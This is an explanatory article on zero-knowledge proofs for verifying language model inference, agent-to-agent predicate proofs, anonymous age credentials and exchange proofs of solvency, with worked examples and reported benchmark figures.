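Most provers for large models rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying the lists (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 5, 1, 3) entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 21. It numbers the four positions with pairs of bits (x, y): 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two formulas reproduce the lists at these positions and also accept other numbers:

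A(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y and B(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y − xy.

The protocol then removes one variable per round.

1. The prover adds up A × B over both values of y, leaves x open and sends the result, g(x) = 11 + 2x − 3x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11 + 10 = 21.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 2, and computes g(2) = 3. The prover now has to show that A(2, y) × B(2, y) adds up to 3 over both values of y.
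3. The prover sends h(y) = 5y − 2y². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 0 + 3 = 3.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and computes h(7) = −63. This must equal A(2, 7) × B(2, 7), which is −9 × 7 = −63.

A prover who claimed 22 would have to send a false g. As with the polynomials in a SNARK, a false formula almost never matches the true one at a point picked at random from a very large set. The prover would then have to defend another false claim, which the last step would expose.

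Checking a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. The verifier needs the value of each list at one random point, which the prover supplies by opening its commitment. A similar protocol checks a whole matrix product at once. According to Xia and colleagues, the prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the matrices.

### Lookups for everything else

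Exponentials and square roots are awkward to express as sums and products. The two sides instead agree on a table of valid inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. In LogUp, a method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, the prover counts how often it used each entry. Suppose it looked up 3, 3 and 5 in a table containing 3, 4 and 5. The verifier checks at a random X that

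1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5) = 2/(X − 3) + 0/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 5).

If the prover had looked up a 6, the left side would contain a term 1/(X − 6) that nothing on the right could match. For a function, a random combination first turns each input-output pair into a single number.

A proof for a language model can need so many lookups that a forbidden value could go undetected. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so if a forbidden value such as 6 occurs exactly p times, it adds p/(X − 6), which is zero. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 108 billion lookups. The prover therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each too small for a forbidden value to occur p times.

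### What provers have achieved

Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers report for their own systems. Comparing the reported times requires knowing what each one covers, because proving one forward pass (a single run of the model over a given text) over 2,048 tokens takes much less work than proving 2,048 separate passes.

| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Developers' figure | Hardware |
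|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One forward pass, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (size not given) | One forward pass, probably 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds | CPU server |
| DeepProve | 124 million | A whole generated text | Up to 174 tokens per minute | CPU server |
| DeepProve | 270 million | A whole generated text | Up to 86 tokens per minute | CPU server |
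| zkAgent | GPT-2 (size not given) | A whole text, 512 tokens | 0.30 seconds per generated token | CPU server |
| Attestable | 31 billion | Generated text | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

These figures come from different machines and security levels, so they can't be ranked against each other. Xia and colleagues also ran several provers themselves on A100 cards with 40 or 80 GB of memory. The last column shows the slowdown relative to running the same computation on the same machine without a proof.

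| System and parameters | What they proved | Time | Runs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7 billion | One layer, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds | 1 | 341 times |
| zkLLM, 7 billion | One layer, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds | 2 | 249 times |
| DeepProve, 270 million | One forward pass, 1,024 tokens | 1,278 seconds | 1 | No baseline |
| DeepProve, 270 million | Prompt of 64 tokens and reply of 512 | 1,319 seconds | 1 | No baseline |
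| VeriLoRA, 7 billion | One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 3 | 11,100 times |

The zkLLM times are for one of the model's 32 layers, so a full forward pass over 2,048 tokens would take about 25.5 minutes, almost twice the developers' figure for a larger model. Xia and colleagues caution that they used a different card and a reworked, interactive version of the code. That version doesn't tie the weight values to the proved claim, so a proof with altered weights still passes. Their timing therefore doesn't show how long a complete zkLLM proof would take.

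For DeepProve, they came closer to replicating the developers' result. With 512 tokens on a 24-thread CPU, they measured 57.1 tokens per minute, against the reported 64 for this setting. But DeepProve's timer starts only after the model has run and recorded its intermediate values, which took 67% of the total 1,615 seconds. With that time included, the rate falls to about 19 tokens per minute.

No single step always takes the most time. In zkLLM, opening the commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, while recording the intermediate values took the most at 2,048, at 44% of the total. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the fixed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while opening the intermediate values rose from 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens to 54.6 at 2,048. Longer texts therefore spread some of the proving time over more tokens. Memory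 is a harder limit, since a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needs more memory than a 40 GB card has.

Proving a full training run would take a vast number of such steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs on texts that an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the work doesn't depend on how long training took. The paper reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These figures are sums of the times for the model's main operations, not timings of one complete proof.

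### One proof for a whole reply

Early estimates of the time needed to prove a long reply were days or weeks, because they assumed a separate proof for every token. At zkLLM's 803 seconds per forward pass, a 512-token reply would take almost five days to prove, and a 2,048-token reply would take 19 days. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, or about 42 hours for 1,000 tokens.

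Most of that work is repetition. A model must generate tokens one after another, but the prover starts when the reply is complete. A single forward pass over the prompt and reply gives the model's prediction at every position. The prover can then show in one proof that each token of the reply agrees with the prediction made at the position before it. DeepProve and zkAgent prove whole texts at once, though only for small models.

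Systems from late 2026 extend this to much larger models. Solberg reports the following times for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on one GPU with 96 GB of memory.

| Text | Time to prove | Relative to running the model | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 50 times | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 seconds |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 seconds | 45 times | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 seconds |
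| 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 41 times | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 seconds |

The proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. All but 16 tokens in each text were prompt, but the cost depends almost entirely on total length. The comparison with running the model uses Solberg's own software. Against a faster standard engine, the factor for 4,096 tokens is about 90. Solberg works for the company MoonMath.ai, and the results are in a preprint, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

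Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some information about the model's internal values. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable is therefore better suited to open models, and to auditors who can handle large files. Solberg proposes to shrink the proof and add zero knowledge with a second proof, which would show that the verifier would accept the first, but has built only one component of it.

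FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, for a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them per token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The prover first needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model.

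FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. A full batch takes nearly four minutes, so no single customer gets a proof in nine seconds. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. However, the developers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply. The system also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and many real conversations are much longer.

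Both systems prove inference on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary inference varies with the hardware and the number of requests. A provider that wants exact proofs has to serve this version, which somewhat reduces quality. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models of similar size scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

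Attestable's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model is harder to assess. It comes from a company blog post that noze dates to August 2026, and the company calls the figures alpha results. Infobae, citing Anthropic's report, says Attestable has published no code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The speed alone is believable, since Sable, whose code is public, reaches 44 tokens per second for a model of the same size. But Attestable also reports proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, a small fraction of the size of Sable's, and the combination of that speed with such small proofs still needs independent confirmation.

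Speed figures also depend on how much risk of a false proof the developers accept. Solberg puts the error of Sable at 2⁻¹⁰³, which Sable achieves partly by requiring extra computation for each forgery attempt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a project aimed at proofs of full replies, makes its proofs smaller by checking the encoded data at fewer random positions. Under the most conservative analysis, its faster settings have error rates of about 2⁻⁶⁰ and 2⁻⁸³ for this check, and the stronger security it aims for depends on an analysis that is still provisional. An attacker can retry any non-interactive proof in private, and could realistically make 2⁶⁰ attempts.

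### Cheaper checks

Few providers would prove every answer if each proof took 50 times as much computation as running the model. They could instead commit to all their answers and prove a random sample, chosen after the commitment. If a provider cheats on a share c of its answers, k random checks catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. If it cheats on 1% of answers, 300 checks catch it 95% of the time. Proving one answer in a hundred would increase the provider's total computation by about half. However, sampling offers little protection for a single important deal, because a provider that cheats once in 10,000 answers would escape 300 checks 97% of the time.

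Committing also takes time and storage. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning service that commits to intermediate results as it works and later recomputes random parts in trusted hardware. This slowed training by 11% to 36%, and the service stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples used to train a 14-billion-parameter model.

Other methods give up cryptographic certainty. TOPLOC, as Solberg describes it, records a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which a verifier with a copy of the model can compare with its own. Providers can also have several parties run the same computation and settle any dispute by checking the step where their results diverge, as long as at least one party is honest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also presents independent recomputation as an alternative to proofs. But whoever recomputes needs the weights and the inputs, which agents with secrets want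 to avoid sharing. If MPC or a similar method already hides the input from the server, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes checks that require only a few extra tokens, although the parties still bear the overhead of the privacy method.

### Which tasks are feasible?

In the table below, "now" means fast enough to use during a negotiation, and "offline" means the agents can wait minutes or hours for the result. An auction needs a proof only if one party, such as the auctioneer, knows all the bids. The auction circuit has 122,000 gates, which is small for a modern prover.

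| Task | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two prices | Now: about 3.5 KB and 0.2 seconds between continents | Now: milliseconds |
| Auction with 1,000 bids | Now: about 3 seconds of network delay | Now |
| Small language model, up to 300 million parameters | Offline | Offline: minutes for a few hundred tokens |
| Language model with 7 to 32 billion parameters | Offline for a few tokens, at 5 to 14 minutes each for 7 billion; not yet for long replies | Offline: about 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens at 13 billion; 1.5 minutes for 4,096 tokens at 32 billion, without zero knowledge |
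| Language model with 400 billion parameters | Not yet | Offline for up to 1,024 tokens; not yet for long conversations |

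## Which facts about private data can an agent prove?

An agent can prove within milliseconds that a secret number lies in a range, that a secret item belongs to a public set, or that an AND/OR combination of such conditions holds. It can prove in about a second that it holds a signed credential with a certain attribute, such as an age over 18. These proofs cover many of the facts that agents ask each other for, including whether a payment is within a limit or a supplier is on an approved list.

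### An order below a cap

Suppose the buyer's agent wants to place a secret order worth 70, and a risk agent must check that the order does not exceed the public cap of 100.

The buyer's agent first commits to the order with a Pedersen commitment, which Torben Pedersen published in 1991:

C = vG + rH

Here v is the value, 70, and r is a large random number. G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, and 70G is the sum of 70 copies of G. The commitment hides v perfectly, because for any other value there is exactly one r that would give the same C. It is binding because anyone able to open C to two values could work out which multiple of H equals G, and no known method does this in a feasible time on today's computers.

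Pedersen commitments can also be added and subtracted. The risk agent doesn't know v, but it can subtract C from 100G:

D = 100G − C = (100 − v)G − rH

D is a commitment to 100 − v, which here is 30. If the order is within the cap, this difference is zero or more. If the order were 120, the difference would be −20. All arithmetic here is modulo a number q of about 76 digits, so −20 becomes the enormous number q − 20. The buyer's agent therefore only has to give a range proof, which shows that D contains a small number, say one that fits into seven bits.

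The agent also needs a range proof for C, because it could otherwise enter an order of −20 and the difference of 120 would pass the first one. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) points out that the permitted range must also be far smaller than q. Otherwise, sums could wrap around unnoticed.

### How a range proof works

The simplest range proof handles one bit at a time. In binary, 30 is 0011110. The prover commits to each of the seven bits separately and proves that each commitment contains 0 or 1. The verifier multiplies the commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, adds them up, and checks that the total equals D, the commitment to 30.

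A commitment to a bit b has the form B = bG + sH. If b is 0, then B = sH. If b is 1, then B − G = sH. So the prover must show that it knows an s that satisfies one of these two equations, without revealing which one.

Claus Schnorr's protocol proves knowledge of s for a single point P = sH in three moves. The prover picks a random w and sends A = wH, the verifier replies with a random number e, and the prover sends z = w + es. The verifier checks that zH = A + eP. A prover who knew e in advance could cheat by picking z first and setting A = zH − eP. The proof for a bit uses this trick. The prover runs the protocol for both points, and the two challenges must add up to the verifier's e. The prover can choose one challenge in advance and fake that half, but it has to answer the other half honestly, and the verifier can't tell which half was faked.

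This takes a separate proof for every bit. Bulletproofs, which Benedikt Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, put all the bits into one commitment. Random challenges then merge all the conditions into a single claim about the inner product of two lists, meaning the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise. Random terms mixed into both lists keep the secret hidden, but sending the lists in full would take 2n numbers for n bits. Instead, the prover repeatedly folds each list in half with a random number from the verifier and sends two points per fold, for a total of 2 log₂ n points, as *A Survey of Multivariate Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (2023) explains. For 32 bits, five folds produce ten points. With nine further elements of 32 bytes each, the proof comes to 608 bytes. Bulletproofs need no secret setup, and a hash function can replace the verifier's challenges.

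The method for a single bit also handles other predicates. To prove that a value is in a short list, the prover shows that the value equals the first entry, the second or the third, without revealing which. For a long list, the parties can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. The prover then shows that it knows a path from its entry to that hash. With a million entries, the path has 20 steps.

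### A gateway between agents

AI agents that work together today usually either send each other raw data, which reveals too much, or accept a claim in ordinary language, such as "I checked, and the order is within the limit". Such a claim can be wrong if the agent made a mistake or if someone planted instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a prototype in which agents exchange range proofs instead.

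In the case study, a trading agent proves to a risk agent that a client's order is at most $10 million. The order is for $7.35 million. A program beside the data makes the proof, and a gateway checks it. The gateway contains no language model, so persuasive text can't make it accept a false claim. It also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so later changes are detectable.

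A governance team defines and signs each predicate, and the gateway checks the signature every time it reads one. If agents could write their own predicates, a compromised agent would register a cap of several billion and place huge orders within it. Control over predicates also matters for privacy, because an agent that chose its own caps could ask whether the order is at most 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, and find any whole number from 0 to 100 in seven questions.

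Each proof is valid for only one request. The gateway issues a fresh random number, and the prover hashes it into the proof together with the names of both agents, the predicate version and the order reference. An agent therefore can't reuse a proof for a small order to get approval for a large one.

Gopalakrishna measured the following medians on a single virtual processor core.

| Proof | Size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
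|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs, 32 bits | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Bulletproofs, 64 bits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Bulletproofs, sixteen 64-bit values at once | 928 bytes | 173 ms | 13.7 ms |
| Separate proof per bit, 32 bits | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |

The two methods differ in speed partly because the Bulletproofs code is written in Rust and the other in Python. The difference in size comes from the mathematics.

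Gopalakrishna reports 6.2 ms, 1.0 ms and 608 bytes for a 32-bit threshold, but the measurements are for one range proof, and a threshold needs two. By the paper's formula, a combined proof of both takes 672 bytes. It should take about as long as a single 64-bit proof, since it covers the same number of bits. That is still fast enough for an agent that has 10 to 50 ms to call a tool. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) discusses a buyer's agent that proves its spending authority without revealing its budget. It gives proving times of seconds to minutes, which is reasonable for complex claims but far too pessimistic for a simple threshold.

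In eleven adversarial tests, the system behaved as intended. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed for another request or an older version of the predicate, and predicates without a valid signature. An agent with an order of $12.5 million couldn't get a proof, and 2,000 random attempts to forge one for a "bit" equal to 2 all failed. Gopalakrishna calls this last test a sanity check. A few thousand random attempts would fail against many insecure systems too, so the case for the method's security rests on mathematical proofs.

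Another 19 checks covered the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents. Neither protocol has a place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna added one.

One author built the prototype, and nobody appears to have replicated the results, though the code is public. Gopalakrishna timed the full procedure only with the slow method, which took about 1.5 seconds, and estimated the time for Bulletproofs. The design assumes that nobody compromises the gateway or the governance keys, and that agents can't place orders by any other route. The gateway and anyone watching the network can see when agents request proofs, so a burst of checks on order limits reveals that someone is trading.

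### Does the committed value match the record?

An agent with a $12.5 million order can't prove that 12.5 million is below 10 million, but it can commit to 7 million and prove that 7 million is below 10 million. The proof doesn't show that the committed value matches the real record. The verifier has to trust someone other than the agent to confirm that.

| Remedy | Whom the verifier trusts | What it requires |
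|---|---|---|
| Signature on the record | The data source | A source that signs commitments |
| Credential | The issuer | A signed attribute that is still up to date |
| Proof about a web session (zkTLS) | The website, and whoever helps to run the session | A live connection, but no change to the website |
| Attestation | The hardware maker and the program that read the value | A secure enclave with its own connection to the source |

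The simplest remedy is for the source to sign the commitment. An order system could sign C, and the risk agent would check the signature along with the range proof. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the prover beside the source, so that the AI agent never handles the value. This works inside one company, but few banks would change their systems to sign commitments for a customer's negotiation.

Proofs about web sessions avoid this problem. The buyer can already see its balance on the bank's website, over a connection protected by TLS, the standard web encryption protocol. But a saved copy of the page proves nothing to the seller, because TLS authenticates data with a key that both the buyer and the bank hold, so the buyer could forge a reply from the bank.

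*DECO* (2019) prevents this by splitting the authentication key between the buyer and the seller, who together act as the browser and use a small MPC to compute the messages to the bank. Once the bank has replied, the buyer commits to the encrypted conversation. The seller reveals its share of the key only after that, so the buyer can check that the reply is authentic but can no longer forge one. The buyer then proves in zero knowledge that the balance in the reply is at least 60. The bank sees an ordinary connection. If a third party takes the seller's place, the seller must trust it not to give its share to the buyer early.

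An attestation can instead show which program produced the commitment. In Gopalakrishna's protocol, the attestation contains a hash of the commitment and the request, and the prover hashes the attestation into the proof, so an attacker can't swap either one. Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone could derive, so the test shows that the protocol runs but not that it is secure. Even an attestation from real hardware would show only which program ran. The program could still receive false data, unless it opens its own encrypted connection to the source from inside the enclave.

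None of these remedies helps with the buyer's limit of 70, because no outside source records what the item is worth to the buyer.

### Credentials that don't identify their holder

A credential is a set of attributes that an issuer has signed, such as a digital driving licence. The holder can use it many times without contacting the issuer again. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, from the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, compares two ways of showing only part of a credential. With selective disclosure, the holder reveals one attribute and hides the rest, but a website that needs only the holder's country would still get the full address. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder proves that a trusted authority signed a licence with an address in the right country, without revealing anything else.

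Selective disclosure also reveals the issuer's signature, which is unique to the credential. Two websites that compare signatures can recognise the same person, even if each learned only that the person is over 18. An anonymous credential avoids this because the holder proves that it has a valid signature without showing the signature.

Cryptographers have had such schemes for decades, but governments sign their documents with other algorithms, mainly ECDSA, which are awkward to handle in a proof. In *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2024) presented a system for these signatures. The system, now called Longfellow, had a reported proving time of 1.2 seconds on mobile devices, depending on the size of the credential. This is much slower than a range proof, because the prover must show that it read a long document correctly, recomputed its hash and checked the signature.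 eid-privacy (2025) found that reading the document is the most demanding step both in Longfellow and in Crescent, another system, from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. Crescent does most of its computation once per credential, which for a mobile driving licence took 140 seconds and 1.1 GB on a workstation.

### Age checks in phone wallets

Proof of age is the main use that has reached the public. Google added zero-knowledge proofs to Google Wallet in 2025, and slides presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, list the dating app Bumble as a user. In September 2026, Google donated the Longfellow code to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe (Shelat, 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*).

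The European Union has an age verification app that member states can adapt or build into their own wallets. Its specification at first only recommended zero-knowledge proofs, which the digital rights network EDRi criticised in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*. Since August 2026, zero-knowledge proofs have been the mandatory way to present a proof of age, with an ordinary signed credential as a fallback, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. Seven countries are running pilots during 2026. Denmark's wallet, AltID, is already available and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that someone is over a certain age, as Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity* reported.

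The second project is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, for identity documents and certificates of all kinds. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Biometric Update's *hashID launches digital wallet with privacy-first age checks and encrypted messaging* reports that the head of hashID, a Spanish company with its own wallet, expects most states to miss that deadline. The EU wallets must support selective disclosure but are not required to support zero-knowledge proofs. In *Europe’s Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended*, Desmarais quotes the Commission's explanation that the EU has not yet agreed on an approach that it can certify.

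Wallets can instead hold a batch of credentials with different signatures and use each one once. Websites then can't match the signatures, but an issuer that keeps a list of them could help identify the holder. Cryptographers disagree about whether this is good enough for a launch. Johannes Schönrich told Desmarais that the wallets are still privacy-friendly and that a second version can add the proofs. Jaap-Henk Hoepman replied that websites won't pay to migrate, and that any website allowed to ask for the older method can force users back to it. Hoepman has the stronger case on this last point, which also applies to the fallback in the age verification app.

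Even a perfect proof of age depends on how the issuer checked the person. The European Commission's *Threat Model* for the app lists cheating during enrolment as an accepted risk and rates it as medium, but rates a weakness in the zero-knowledge proofs as low.

### Claims without a precise predicate

All these proofs need a condition that a circuit can check. Nobody can write "this offer is reasonable" as such a condition, and Gopalakrishna notes the same problem with judging whether a message to a client is appropriate.

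Agents can agree on a precise substitute for "the offer is reasonable", for example that the price is within 10% of the average of the last 20 public sales. Proving this takes little computation, but a seller with a damaged item could meet the condition and still be asking too much. The agents could also commit to a language model, run it on a prompt asking whether the offer is reasonable, and prove what it output. That takes far longer and shows only that the model produced that output from that prompt. The output may be wrong, or the seller may have worded the prompt to get a yes.

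Some precise claims also can't be proved, because the prover could leave out relevant data. For example, a seller may want to prove that it has no better offer. It can prove that no offer in a committed list exceeds 60, but not that the list is complete. To confirm that the list is complete, the buyer needs a third party that sees every offer, such as a marketplace that all bidders must use.

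## Can an exchange prove that it is solvent without opening its books?

Cryptocurrency exchanges face the problem of the incomplete list on a large scale. An exchange holds its customers' coins much as a bank holds deposits, and customers can't see whether the coins are still there. Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, lost more than $450 million of its customers' assets, and FTX collapsed in November 2022.

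An exchange is solvent if it has at least as much as it owes, so it has to prove claims about both its assets and its liabilities. The assets are fairly easy to prove. Anyone can look up on a public blockchain how many coins belong to a key, and the exchange can sign a message to show that it controls the key. But proving assets isn't enough, because an exchange with 80 coins is solvent if it owes its customers 60 and insolvent if it owes them 100.

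In 2011 Mt. Gox moved more than 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction to calm sceptical customers, according to *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015). This showed that it controlled the coins but not how much it owed, and it exposed its addresses and the size of its business. Around the time of FTX's bankruptcy, several exchanges published lists of their wallet addresses. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that such a list doesn't even prove that the exchange controls the keys.

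Giving each customer a separate address wouldn't solve the problem. The exchange could show the same address to two customers with equal balances. Every transfer between customers would also require a blockchain transaction, with a fee and a wait of about an hour.

### A Merkle sum tree

Suppose an exchange owes three customers 30, 50 and 20 coins. Gregory Maxwell proposed a way to publish the total so that each customer can check it without seeing the whole list. In his Merkle sum tree, each customer's leaf contains their balance and a single hash computed from that balance, their ID and a random number. The exchange adds an empty account to make four leaves and joins them in pairs. Each parent node contains the sum of the two balances below it and a hash computed from those balances and the two hashes stored with them. The 30 and 50 add up to 80 in one parent, the 20 and 0 add up to 20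 in the other, and the root contains the total of 100.

The exchange publishes the root. The customer with 30 coins receives their leaf's random number, the neighbouring leaf (50), and the node for the other half of the tree (20). They add 30 and 50, hash the result, add 20, hash again, and compare the outcome with the published root.

Maxwell's original version hashed only the sum of the two balances, not each balance separately. Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues list it as insecure. In the example, the exchange could publish a total of 50 by telling the customer with 30 that the neighbour has 20, and the customer with 50 that the neighbour has 0. Both customers would compute a sum of 50 and get the same hash. The exchange would then tell these two that the other half of the tree contains 0, and tell the third customer that the first two customers' half contains 30. All three checks would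 succeed, even though the published total omits half the debt. Hashing the balances separately prevents this, because the two pairs of balances would produce different hashes.

The repaired tree still leaks information. The customer with 30 coins learns that somebody has exactly 50, and everyone learns the exchange's total liabilities and how they change from one proof to the next.

If the exchange hides the balances, it could cheat with negative numbers. In the open tree, a fake customer with −40 coins in the empty leaf would reduce the total to 60, but all three customers would see a negative number among the nodes they received. A commitment would hide the minus sign, so the exchange has to add a range proof that each balance is a small non-negative number. Fake customers with positive balances do no harm, because they only increase what the exchange appears to owe.

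### Hiding both totals

Dagher and colleagues designed Provisions to prove solvency without revealing the exchange's total assets or total liabilities. The exchange publishes a Pedersen commitment to each customer's balance, together with a range proof, and privately gives each customer the random number needed to check their own entry. Anyone can add the commitments to get a commitment to the total liabilities, here 100. Each entry also contains a commitment to the customer's username, so the exchange can't assign one entry to two customers with the same balance.

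To prove its assets, the exchange mixes its own public keys with many other people's keys from the blockchain. For each key, it publishes a commitment to either the key's full balance or zero. It then proves that it knows the private key for every key whose balance it committed to, without revealing which keys those are. If the exchange owns two keys with 70 and 40 coins, the commitments for the whole set add up to a commitment to 110.

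Subtracting the liabilities gives a commitment to 10, and a final range proof shows that the difference is not negative. The public learns that the exchange can cover its customers' balances. It also learns roughly how many customers the exchange has, unless the exchange pads the list with empty accounts.

For 2 million customers, a single server needed a few hours to make the proof, which took up less than 20 GB. Most of that space went to the range proofs, which handled each 51-bit balance one bit at a time. Two million range proofs would take up about 1.3 GB with Bulletproofs, which came three years later. A customer can check their own entry in under 10 milliseconds, but checking everyone's takes about as long as making the proof, so Dagher and colleagues leave that to a public auditor. Their proof of assets excludes addresses that require several signatures and those whose public key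 has not yet appeared on the blockchain.

In 2021, Ji and Chalkias published DAPOL+, which arranges such commitments in a Merkle sum tree so that the exchange has to publish only the root. Padding hides the number of customers. According to Falzon and colleagues, DAPOL+ fixed the flawed padding of an earlier version but gave customers longer paths to check. This kind of proof suits any total that its publisher would like to understate, such as a count of disease cases or of votes against a candidate.

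### What exchanges adopted after FTX

To confirm the total in a summation tree like DAPOL+'s, an auditor has to recheck every customer's path. With a SNARK, the exchange can prove the whole sum at once, and anyone can check the proof without seeing any balances.

Binance introduced a Merkle tree in November 2022. By its own account, the leaves contained only hashes, so the root didn't prove any total, and fake accounts could have had negative balances. In February 2023 it added SNARKs. Each proof covered 864 customers with up to 350 kinds of coin and took a 32-core server about 110 seconds. Binance planned to cover all its customers in two hours with 1,000 such servers, for about $1,000. The system requires a secret setup, and at launch customers had to trust Binance with it, because Binance was still working on a way to divide it among several parties.

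OKX (2023) chose STARKs, a type of proof that needs no secret setup. In October 2023, after a year of monthly reports, OKX claimed reserves of 103% in bitcoin, ether and the dollar-linked coin USDT. The security firm OtterSec later built an improved version of OKX's design for the exchange Backpack and published a server that checks the proofs (OtterSec, *PoRv2*, 2025). *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) lists Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io among the exchanges that now offer proofs of solvency.

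Loans complicate these proofs. A customer who borrows bitcoin against dollars and then sells the bitcoin has a negative bitcoin balance. Binance's circuit therefore allows a negative balance in one coin, as long as the customer's net worth is not negative.

Within days of the launch, Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency*, found a way around this rule. For each coin, the circuit packed the customers' total holdings, their total debt and the coin's price into one number before hashing it. It checked the size of the holdings and debt but not of the price. If each field had two decimal digits instead of 64 bits, a debt of 2 and a price of 3 would become 203, but so would a debt of 1 and a price of 103. The exchange could therefore have shifted debt into the price between one batch of customers and the next. At the inflated price, a fake customer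 with a single coin would have appeared to hold enough to cover almost any debt. Binance fixed the error, but nobody can rely on proofs made before the fix.

Enrico Bottazzi, a researcher at Privacy Scaling Explorations, described an attack that works even without such a bug in the circuit, according to ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism*. Suppose the exchange invents a customer who owns $100 million of an obscure token and owes $90 million in bitcoin. The circuit accepts this customer, and the exchange's bitcoin liabilities fall by $90 million. The exchange has to show more of the obscure token, but it may be unable to sell that token when real customers want their bitcoin. ForkLog also reported that Binance had proposed recording each loan's collateral in the circuit.

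### Catching an omitted customer

All these systems depend on customers to notice that the exchange has left them out. If each omitted customer checks with probability p, independently of the others, the exchange omits k customers undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of customers who check | 100 dropped: chance that nobody notices | 500 dropped: chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
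| 0.01% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Less than one in a billion |

The formula doesn't include the size of the exchange or the account balances. Omitting 100 large accounts is therefore no riskier than omitting 100 small ones, so an exchange hiding a large shortfall would omit its richest customers. Dagher and colleagues expect rich customers to check more often, which would make omitting them riskier.

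In *LPOR*, Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) try to make it easier for customers to check that their balances are included, so that more of them do. The exchange divides each balance into standard amounts, such as 1 or 0.1 bitcoin, and publishes them all in a table under coded identifiers. Customers look for their own rows, and anyone can add up the total. Kim and colleagues calculate that the chance of detection would rise from under 10% to as much as 99% if the exchange leaves out 100 customers. This assumes that participation rises from at most 0.1% to 5%, which they didn't test on real customers. The design also gives up some privacy because the identifiers are hashes made without a secret random number, so anyone who knows or guesses a customer's account details could find their balance.

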